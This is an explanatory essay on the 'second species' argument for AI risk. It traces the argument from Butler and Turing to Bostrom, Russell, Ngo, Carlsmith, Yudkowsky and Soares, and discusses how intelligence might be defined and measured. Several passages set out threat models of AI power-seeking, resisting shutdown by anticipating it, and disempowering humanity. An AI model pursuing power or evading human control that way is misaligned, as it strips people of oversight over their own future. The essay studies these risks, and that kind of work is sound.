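# General intelligence as a decisive threshold, and sharing the world with a non-human intelligence

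## What is the argument, and who first made it?

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but whether they survive the next hundred years depends on what people decide about forests, hunting and land, and hardly at all on what gorillas do. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. The second species argument extends this explanation to machines. If humans rule other species through intelligence, then more intelligent machines could come to rule humans. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, predict and solve problems to reach any goal. General intelligence works across very many kinds of task, including ones the system hasn't been prepared for.

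An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts each one slightly, over billions of automated repetitions, to make correct answers more likely, as the online magazine AI Frontiers explains in its *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). An AI agent makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, guided by some picture of how the world works. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), uses roughly this definition. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence far exceeds humans on virtually all such tasks.

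### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. They do so because of their cognitive abilities.
3. Machines can exceed those abilities.
4. Greater ability brings greater power.
5. The machines' aims may conflict with human aims.
6. So humans could lose control of their own future.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about natural history, and they can be tested by asking why humans dominate other species. If accumulated culture explains most of that dominance, rather than individual brains, premise 2 needs at least rewording. Premise 3 depends on what it means to be smarter than someone else, whether anything is already smarter than humans, and whether machines can become so or will reach a limit first. Premise 4 depends on whether general intelligence is a threshold or a matter of degree, and whether greater intelligence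 brings power. Premise 5 raises the question of how humans and a smarter intelligence could share the world, since conflicting aims do little harm where both sides can have enough of what they want. The conclusion fails if humans could stay in control of something smarter than themselves.

People often state the argument with steps missing. The version in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) goes straight from the arrival of a "species" with superior cognitive abilities to humans losing control and the future losing most of its value. It omits premises 4 and 5, and so leaves out the possibility that a very able machine might pursue nothing humans would object to. In one sentence of *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and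 that humans therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. His conclusion is more modest than AI Impacts', because the problem may be solvable.

### Two kinds of threshold

People who call general intelligence a decisive threshold may mean a threshold in ability, where a small improvement in a mind greatly widens what it can do, or a threshold in power, beyond which one party can decide the future of the others.

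Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compare the threshold in ability to nuclear fission. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that a reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and keeps growing if each produces slightly more than one, though the physics is the same in both cases. They think minds have at least one such threshold too, because a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts.

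A threshold in ability and a threshold in power can each exist without the other. Suppose that ten companies each train a model which, within the same week, goes from competence in a few subjects to competence in everything from plumbing to tax law. All ten models have crossed a threshold in ability, but they are evenly matched, each runs on computers that its owner can switch off, and none can dictate to anybody. Suppose instead that machines get 10 percent better every year at the tasks that win wars and markets, while people stay as they are. After 25 years the machines are almost eleven times as good as when they started (1.1 to the power of 25 is about 10.8). At some point they may become able, acting together, to overcome any human opposition. They would then have crossed a threshold in power without any sudden jump in ability.

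The conclusion depends only on the threshold in power. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that AIs need only keep improving at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, whether quickly or slowly. Carlsmith likewise does not regard a sudden escalation in AI capabilities as essential. A threshold in ability does matter for timing. If one may lie ahead, waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task could leave almost no time to react. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this mistake to that of a spectator who watches early hominids make fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. Russell adds that nobody should expect one identifiable moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence", because its abilities in different kinds of thinking are so uneven.

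### From Butler to Yudkowsky and Soares

Samuel Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he published "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He asked what sort of creature would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that humans were building it themselves. He wrote that machines were acquiring a self-regulating power that would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler suggested, perhaps not seriously, that they might be quite comfortable, since the machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. Then he called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He was writing about machines such as watches and steamships, none of which could think, but his article already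 contains the full comparison with animals and the idea that control might pass to machines through dependence, without a fight.

The mathematician Alan Turing had described such a machine on paper, and in 1951 he gave two talks about the consequences. Gonçalves (2023) quotes one of them, a BBC broadcast of 15 May, at length in *Irony with a Point*. Turing said pigs or rats could in theory overtake humans, but nobody worries because people have lived with them for so long without the animals getting much cleverer. He thought machines were a nearer danger, which would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all. He said people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep the machines down by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing proposed that a competent schoolmaster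 teach a fairly simple machine that could learn from experience, so that its education would make it more elaborate. Once the method worked, he expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Scholars disagree about how literally Turing meant this. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who stood to lose their privileged position, and argues that Turing hoped his machines would spread power more widely. Russell believes Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives at odds with human benefit. But in the lecture itself, the machines take control because they outthink people and never die, and Turing doesn't discuss what they might want.

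It barely comes up in 1997 either, by which time the statistician I. J. Good had added his idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. In his column *Come in humans, your time is up*, Kevin Warwick (1997), a professor of cybernetics at Reading, argued that humans dominate through intelligence, that machines will overtake them in it, and that humans will then face "a life of slavery". He thought people could not simply switch the machines off, because a country that turned off its automated defences in wartime would lay itself open to attack, and the internet is too big, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to turn it off. But he was much surer of the outcome than his reasons justified, and he never explains in the column why machines would want the human farms he predicted. In an interview, Christopher's *Kevin Warwick*, he said more carefully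 that humans dominate through intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". If that power has to come from somewhere other than intelligence, premise 4 is not automatic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the comparison with gorillas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. The requirement of general intelligence rules out calculators and chess programs. Bostrom also noted that humans have an advantage gorillas never had: "we get to make the first move".

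Bostrom gave more of the reasoning in a talk the following year, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015). He compared the brain of Kanzi, an ape that had mastered 200 symbols, with that of the physicist Edward Witten. Witten's is a little larger and perhaps wired somewhat differently. The differences cannot be very complicated, he argued, because only 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. If such minor changes lead from broken branches to intercontinental missiles, then a further change in what does the thinking could have enormous consequences. He also questioned whether humans could switch a superintelligence off. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reason to switch humanity off, but they failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence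 would do this better. Bostrom also supplied the reason for conflict that Turing and Warwick had left out, which is that a highly intelligent machine need not have goals that humans would find worthwhile. A machine set on solving a hard mathematical problem might convert the planet into a computer to do it, and consider people only as a possible interruption. Bostrom called this a cartoon example. It shows only that a harmless-sounding goal can give a machine a reason to do harm.

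Russell gave the argument the first of its two common names, the "gorilla problem". In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he describes it as the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. His gorillas have a slightly different role from Bostrom's. Their ancestors accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago, so they stand for a maker overtaken by what it made. Elsewhere in the book, he compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of an alien civilisation that has told us it will land in thirty to fifty years, except that people have some say over AI. He later traced the conflict of aims to people's own instructions. In his view, a highly competent machine with a badly specified objective is enough to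 cause the conflict, even if the machine doesn't develop a will of its own.

The other name, the second species argument, comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo found the argument plausible but thought the usual statement relied on vague concepts, so he rebuilt it as four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals; those goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want; and the AIs will end up controlling humanity's future. The claim about agents is the important addition, because a system could be brilliant and pursue nothing in particular. Ngo observes in the conclusion that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence. Judging each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones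 hold, he was most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals.

Carlsmith is more critical of the analogy, which he calls "suggestive, but far from airtight". He first gives the good reason that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of the mice was never in their hands. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. A defender can reply that intelligence brings dominance only past a certain level, which humans reached and chimpanzees did not. That reply brings a threshold back into the argument, though humans have already passed it and machines need not still have it ahead of them. Carlsmith also notes that human control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for the control humans do have. He thinks it matters more that chimpanzees did nothing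 to steer human evolution, whereas humans can shape many aspects of what they build.

Carlsmith rests his own case on the incentives of agents that plan well, rather than on a comparison with gorillas. Such agents have a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. If people lose control of them, the result could be disempowerment, the loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. Carlsmith broke this argument into six premises, gave each a rough probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

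Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book, are far more certain. Premise 5 is that the machines' aims *may* conflict with human ones, but they think that with present methods the aims almost certainly will, because of how training works. Developers adjust a model's weights until its outputs look right, rather than writing aims into it, and the drives that form in the process may be very strange. They compare this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and produced a species that likes sweetness and invented a sweetener with no energy in it. For their ape comparison they use the orangutan, whose forest people clear without ill will because they want the land. They also assume less capable machines than Bostrom did. According to AI Frontiers, they think an AGI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would already outcompete humanity, since it could copy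 itself almost at once, think much faster and work around the clock.

People still compare AI's relationship to humans with humans' relationship to apes, and not always as a warning. In an interview that aired in October 2026, Elon Musk said that chimpanzees cannot give humans orders and that people would find it just as hard to command an AI far cleverer than themselves. *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also drew some comfort from the comparison, because humans do not usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, and an AI might have as little interest in running human affairs. Humans' treatment of orangutans counts against that hope.

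In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), the writer Mike Brock criticises the use of animal comparisons. He writes that the gorilla comparison gives the listener "a picture of helplessness" but does not establish which capacities would put people in the gorilla's place, or how those capacities would turn into power over people who resist. Ngo and Carlsmith had partly answered this by describing the planning and goals that a dangerous system would need. It is harder to answer Brock's other objection, that people often discuss what a vastly more intelligent machine would do before anyone has established what "intelligent" means.

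## What does it mean to be smarter than someone else?

People who call one mind smarter than another usually mean that it is better at every task, that it is better on average, or that it has more of some underlying ability that helps with nearly everything. A mind can be smarter than another by one of these standards but not by a different one. The second species argument also needs a comparison that works for gorillas, people and machines alike. IQ doesn't provide one, because an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that scoring machines relative to the average would mean little, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average machine would keep improving. Biological success is also a poor measure. If it meant leaving the most offspring, they remark, bacteria might be the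 most intelligent life on Earth.

### Better at every task

If one mind does at least as well as another at every task, and better at some, we can rank it higher without deciding which tasks matter most. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs separate skills for running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them.

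One mind is rarely better than another at everything. A pocket calculator beats every mathematician at long division. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the tasks include every environment a computer could simulate, no agent is better at all of them than an agent that behaves differently. If two agents behave differently, then at some point, after identical experiences, one turns left and the other turns right. One possible environment leads up to that moment, then gives full reward forever for turning left and nothing for turning right. Another does the reverse. Each agent therefore does better somewhere, even if one of them is a fool, and people can call either one better at everything only by leaving most of the possible tasks off the list.

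### Better on average

An average lets a mind make up for weakness at one task with strength at another, but somebody has to decide how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter looked for a way to decide this without referring to humans. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and found that most describe an individual pursuing goals in surroundings it does not fully know. They condensed these into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that into a formula:

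Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything it has seen so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a chess opponent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason animal trainers do, which is that they cannot assume the agent understands instructions.
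- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter think the same principle applies to Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people continue a pattern of shapes. The correct continuation follows from the simplest rule.

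A small example with only three environments shows how the weights work.

| Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A scores 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.60, and B scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5875, so A is slightly smarter. If all three environments count equally, the same two agents average 0.57 for A and 0.77 for B, so B is much smarter. A leads only when the simplest environment carries more than five-ninths of the total weight, and the formula happens to give it four-sevenths.

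The choice of weights can therefore determine who counts as smarter, and several researchers have disputed Legg and Hutter's choice. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's performance in environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determines its score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

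A more damaging problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long text. In this formula, however, the bits are in the exponent, so a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Hutter, who had helped invent the score, and Leike showed that for any agent a computer could run, somebody can choose a language that puts it as close to the top of the ranking as they like, even if the agent does nothing. In such a language, a very short program describes a world that gives zero reward forever after any departure from that agent's behaviour. Leike and Hutter consider these languages unnatural, but they conceded that they knew of no successful way to define a natural one.

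Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. The formula is still useful because it shows that a claim about overall intelligence is incomplete without tasks and weights. Majumdar (2026) goes further in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that a system can be general relative to a stated range of tasks, a frequency for each task, a way of scoring and a budget of resources, and that calling it general without stating these is "not false but undefined". Majumdar also proves that a system can meet such a standard and then fail it after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks.

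### A factor behind many abilities

The weights given to different abilities would matter much less if those abilities were correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, contributes to all of them. If a strong g exists, almost any sensible set of weights will put people in nearly the same order.

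Statisticians estimate g by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. If four tests were unrelated, the best combination would account for about a quarter of the variation, and if they were perfectly correlated, it would account for all of it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent among humans.

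Such a pattern does not prove that people have one underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that the overlap between samples is enough to make the scores correlate. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a cause in the mind that would explain it. The evidence for the pattern is very strong, but its cause is still disputed.

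Krakauer then treated AI models as the test-takers. He compiled scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). More than half of the possible scores were missing, so most of his results come from smaller groups. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and two levels of mathematics, one factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share was 80 percent for models released in the next six months and 64 percent for the period after that, which had only four models, too few for a statistical test. The fall is better supported on a set of five benchmarks that adds advanced science questions. There, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent between the first two of these periods, though with just seven models in each.

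Some of the common factor reflects only progress, since newer models beat older ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed this trend from the 19 models with complete scores on the five benchmarks, the factor's share dropped from 90 to 77 percent. That is still higher than the usual human figure, but it doesn't show that the models have more general intelligence than people, because the percentage measures how closely their scores move together and would be just as high if all of them were bad at everything. The scores may also move together because companies train their models on much of the same text and aim at the same benchmarks.

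Krakauer thinks the falling share reflects specialisation. Once he removed the common factor, most pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, so models that did unusually well in advanced science for their overall level tended to do unusually badly at school arithmetic. The method produces part of this effect. When a factor weights five tests almost equally, what remains of a model's scores after removing it must add up to roughly zero, so a relative strength on one test means a relative weakness elsewhere.

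A factor found in one population may not carry over to another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but this does not make them as capable as people in general. Being good at IQ puzzles may go along with far fewer other abilities in machines than in humans. Krakauer adds that models now work with search engines and programs that run code, so testing them without these is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. It is therefore unclear whether to compare a human with the model alone or with the model and its tools.

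### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks count, and on whether a system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) compares several. OpenAI's definition requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked for a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. An autonomous program trained to outperform humans at every paid job would meet OpenAI's definition, but if it needed a million practice games to learn a new card game, it would rate poorly on Chollet's measure.

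Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general" because they think humans are specialists too. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but modern chess programs are much better, and they say he only looks good because other people are so bad at chess. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains are short of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This seems right, but it barely weakens the second species argument, because humans came to control the fate of gorillas with whatever limited generality humans have.

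Superintelligence sets a higher bar, though people disagree about how high. In 1965, I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Bostrom requires this only in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* describes three forms such a mind could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would fit about 27 years of thinking into a day. A collective superintelligence joins many smaller minds, none of which need be cleverer than a person, into a whole that far outperforms any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, as humans think better than chimpanzees. The comparison with gorillas fits this last form most closely, because a gorilla presumably would not invent the rifle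 even with a thousand years to think.

The most demanding definition comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind that includes Legg and Hutter. In *From AGI to ASI*, they set AGI at the level of the median human, but they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks because AI abilities are so uneven. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. They ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

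The date keeps the human standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and in the extreme case they could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A system that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI. One copy of the "moderately genius" AGI that worries Yudkowsky and Soares would also fall short of ASI. But Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and copying is one of the main advantages Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so the two groups may disagree less than their definitions suggest.

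### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks all such definitions rest on a mistake. On his website, The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" "a meaningless concept", because intelligence has many dimensions. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) observes that nobody has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but its other abilities are weak by human standards. Kelly also expects that a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would, just as no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting.

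Kelly's argument from trade-offs does not rule out a superintelligence. As CITP replies, a superintelligence does not have to be the best possible at anything and "only needs to outperform us". It could do that even if it lost to a specialised chess program at chess, as a general mind may well do. Humans have trade-offs too, and Kelly does not show that human minds combine abilities as well as any mind could.

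Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Legg and Hutter that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments, and that it is more general the wider the range of both. But they argue that any single number for it would be arbitrary. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways no human can see. They argue that this doesn't prove the system is stupid, since people fall for optical illusions that might look just as ridiculous to a different kind of mind. Nor does a brilliant result on one kind of test show that a system is good at others. They think AI is much more likely to far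 exceed humans in many areas and lag in some than to outperform them at virtually everything.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the label "superhuman". She asks how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". In her view, the label hides what people value most about being human. She may be right about that, and she does not deny that powerful AI can be dangerous. But her point does not undermine the second species argument, which depends on the ability to reach goals. A machine without empathy could be very good at reaching goals, and its lack of empathy would hardly make it safer.

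The usual reply to Kelly is that his reasoning would also make it meaningless to say that humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Russell makes this reply in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, and calls the conclusion "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. He supports the comparison by noting that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits.

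Adding an agent C to the earlier example, with scores of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95, shows that one weakness need not make two agents hard to rank. C is slightly worse than A in the simplest environment, as humans probably are at recalling digits, but it beats A unless that environment carries more than eleven-twelfths of the total weight. A and C are therefore much easier to rank than A and B, whose order depends heavily on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can still say that the exact size of C's lead is arbitrary, but few people would need to know it.

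Yudkowsky and Soares define "human-level" intelligence without a general scale, as whatever it takes to build and maintain a technological civilisation. Humans have it and chimpanzees do not. In *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine aliens with technology about as advanced as ours who are better than humans at poker and worse at abstract mathematics, or who think more slowly but remember more. They consider it rather pointless to ask whether these aliens are exactly as intelligent as humans, but both species would count as human-level. They are willing to drop the phrase if someone has a better one.

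Their approach suits the second species argument, but it requires "smarter" to refer to the same abilities when people explain why humans dominate chimpanzees and when they predict that machines will surpass humans. Recalling digits is clearly not one of those abilities, and doing well in exams may not be either. A machine could beat every human on a long list of benchmarks and still be unable to carry out a plan that takes a month. It would be less worrying than a machine that mistook strawberries for poodles but was better than any government at planning, persuasion and invention.

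## Do we know of anything smarter than humans?

The second species argument usually assumes that people know of nothing smarter than themselves. Whether that is true depends partly on which people we mean. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that a comparison with "humans" in AI companies' definitions could refer to the best person at a task, a person picked at random, an average over everybody, or many people working together. Something could be smarter than a typical person, and even than the best person in a dozen fields, but still fall well short of what humanity can do as a whole.

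### Animals

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, compared with nearly 5 for an African elephant's and about 8 for a sperm whale's. But large bodies need large brains to run them, and some brains pack their neurons much more tightly than others. Neuroscientists therefore prefer to count neurons, especially those in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and, in people, language.

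In *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated the number of neurons in an elephant's brain by dissolving the tissue into a liquid and counting cell nuclei in samples of it. They found 257 billion neurons, about three times the human total of 86 billion. But nearly 98 percent were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's.

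Whales are a harder case. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) counted cells in thin slices of brain from the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, and estimated that its cortex holds about 37 billion neurons. Similar counts in humans give roughly 20 billion. Herculano-Houzel doubts the whale figure because the hoofed mammals most closely related to whales have sparsely packed neurons in their cortices. Even if the figure is right, we can't infer the whale's abilities from it. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, and we can't tell from that alone how intelligent they were compared with us. Nobody has seen a pilot whale solve a problem that people can't, but an animal without hands, living in the open sea, has little chance to show an experimenter what it can do.

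A young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at a memory test. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa flashed five numerals at scattered positions on a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares. Participants had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80 percent of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen, Ayumu still got about 80 percent right, while the students fell to about 40 percent.

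Ayumu had practised far more than the students. When Silberberg and Kearns (2009) and Cook and Wilson (2010) each gave a few people extended practice at the task, those people matched or exceeded Ayumu's accuracy. The famous experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Russell's remark that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans. Even if he were right, it would matter little to the second species argument. Many animals outdo people at something, as Kevin Kelly's squirrel does at remembering where its acorns are, but no animal is known to be better at the planning and invention that matter for that argument.

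### Extraterrestrials

Nobody has confirmed any sign of intelligence beyond Earth. The astronomer Frank Drake began the modern search in 1960, when he pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars. Price and colleagues (2020) reported on 1,327 nearby stars for the Breakthrough Listen project and could attribute every signal they found to human interference. Other astronomers look for waste heat, since a civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to give off that energy as infrared radiation. Griffith and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that re-emitted more than 85 percent of its starlight this way.

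Searches so far have covered very little of what there is to search. A radio signal could come from any direction, at any frequency, strength and time. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) estimated the fraction of these possibilities that radio searches had covered, and compared it to the volume of a large hot tub relative to that of Earth's oceans.

We can conclude little from a search that was unlikely to detect anything. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that another civilisation exists, and that the searches so far had a 1 percent chance of detecting it if it exists. Finding nothing should lower your estimate only to 49.7 percent. If the searches had had a 90 percent chance of detecting it, finding nothing would lower your estimate to about 9 percent.

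Some people see stronger evidence in the absence of alien visitors. The physicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a civilisation able to travel between stars could spread across the galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age, so the absence of visitors suggests that there are no such civilisations. But a very intelligent civilisation might stay at home. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord combined scientists' uncertainty about each step from lifeless chemistry to detectable technology. They estimated a 39 to 85 percent chance, depending on the assumptions, that humans are alone in the observable universe. That leaves a substantial chance that humans are not alone, so people can fairly say only that they know of no smarter extraterrestrials.

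### Companies, states and markets

An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals, the company seems to have more of it than any of its employees.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups have something like the general intelligence that psychologists measure in individuals. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, they gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation in scores. The average intelligence of a group's members was only weakly correlated with this factor (about 0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Groups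 scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when no one person dominated the conversation.

Other psychologists challenged this. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies and found that individual IQ explained most of the differences between groups, while turn-taking in conversation did not help. Credé and Howardson (2017) re-analysed data from several earlier studies and found little support for a general factor. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) responded with an analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 studies, which again supported a common factor and gave more weight to how members worked together than to their individual skill. This dispute has limited bearing on whether groups are smarter than individuals, because a common factor would show that some small groups are consistently better than others, which could be true even if every group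 did worse than its cleverest member.

People who pool their efforts do best at work they can divide, such as building an airliner. They do much less well at work that has to pass through a single mind, such as chess, where a thousand ordinary players together don't equal a champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against more than 50,000 people worldwide, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players, and he won.

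It is also unclear whether an organisation is a being in its own right, separate from its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that it can be. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting, in which three directors agree that their company should invest in a project only if it is both safe and profitable. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and Carla thinks it is profitable but unsafe. Two of them think it is safe and two think it is profitable, but two oppose investing. If the board votes on the reasons and follows the result, the company will invest although most of its directors think it should not. A group that reasons consistently over time may therefore have to hold views that most of its members reject.

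A company can pursue aims that few of its people share, as critics of capitalism have long said. But people still cast every vote. A company would do nothing if all its people went home, whereas humans can run their affairs without gorillas. Organisations are better understood as a way for humans to be smart together, and they raise the standard that any other candidate for something smarter than humans has to meet. They also fall short, by definition, of Bostrom's collective superintelligence. This answer will become less convincing as companies hand more of their decisions to machines.

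### AI at the frontier of mathematics and physics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how regularly prime numbers occur. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was more than 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Alpöge published only the code because he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding the argument.

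It took about a day to establish that the proof was correct. The main danger with a computer-checked proof is that the code might prove a slightly different statement from the intended one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers isolated the standard wording of the hypothesis and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result.

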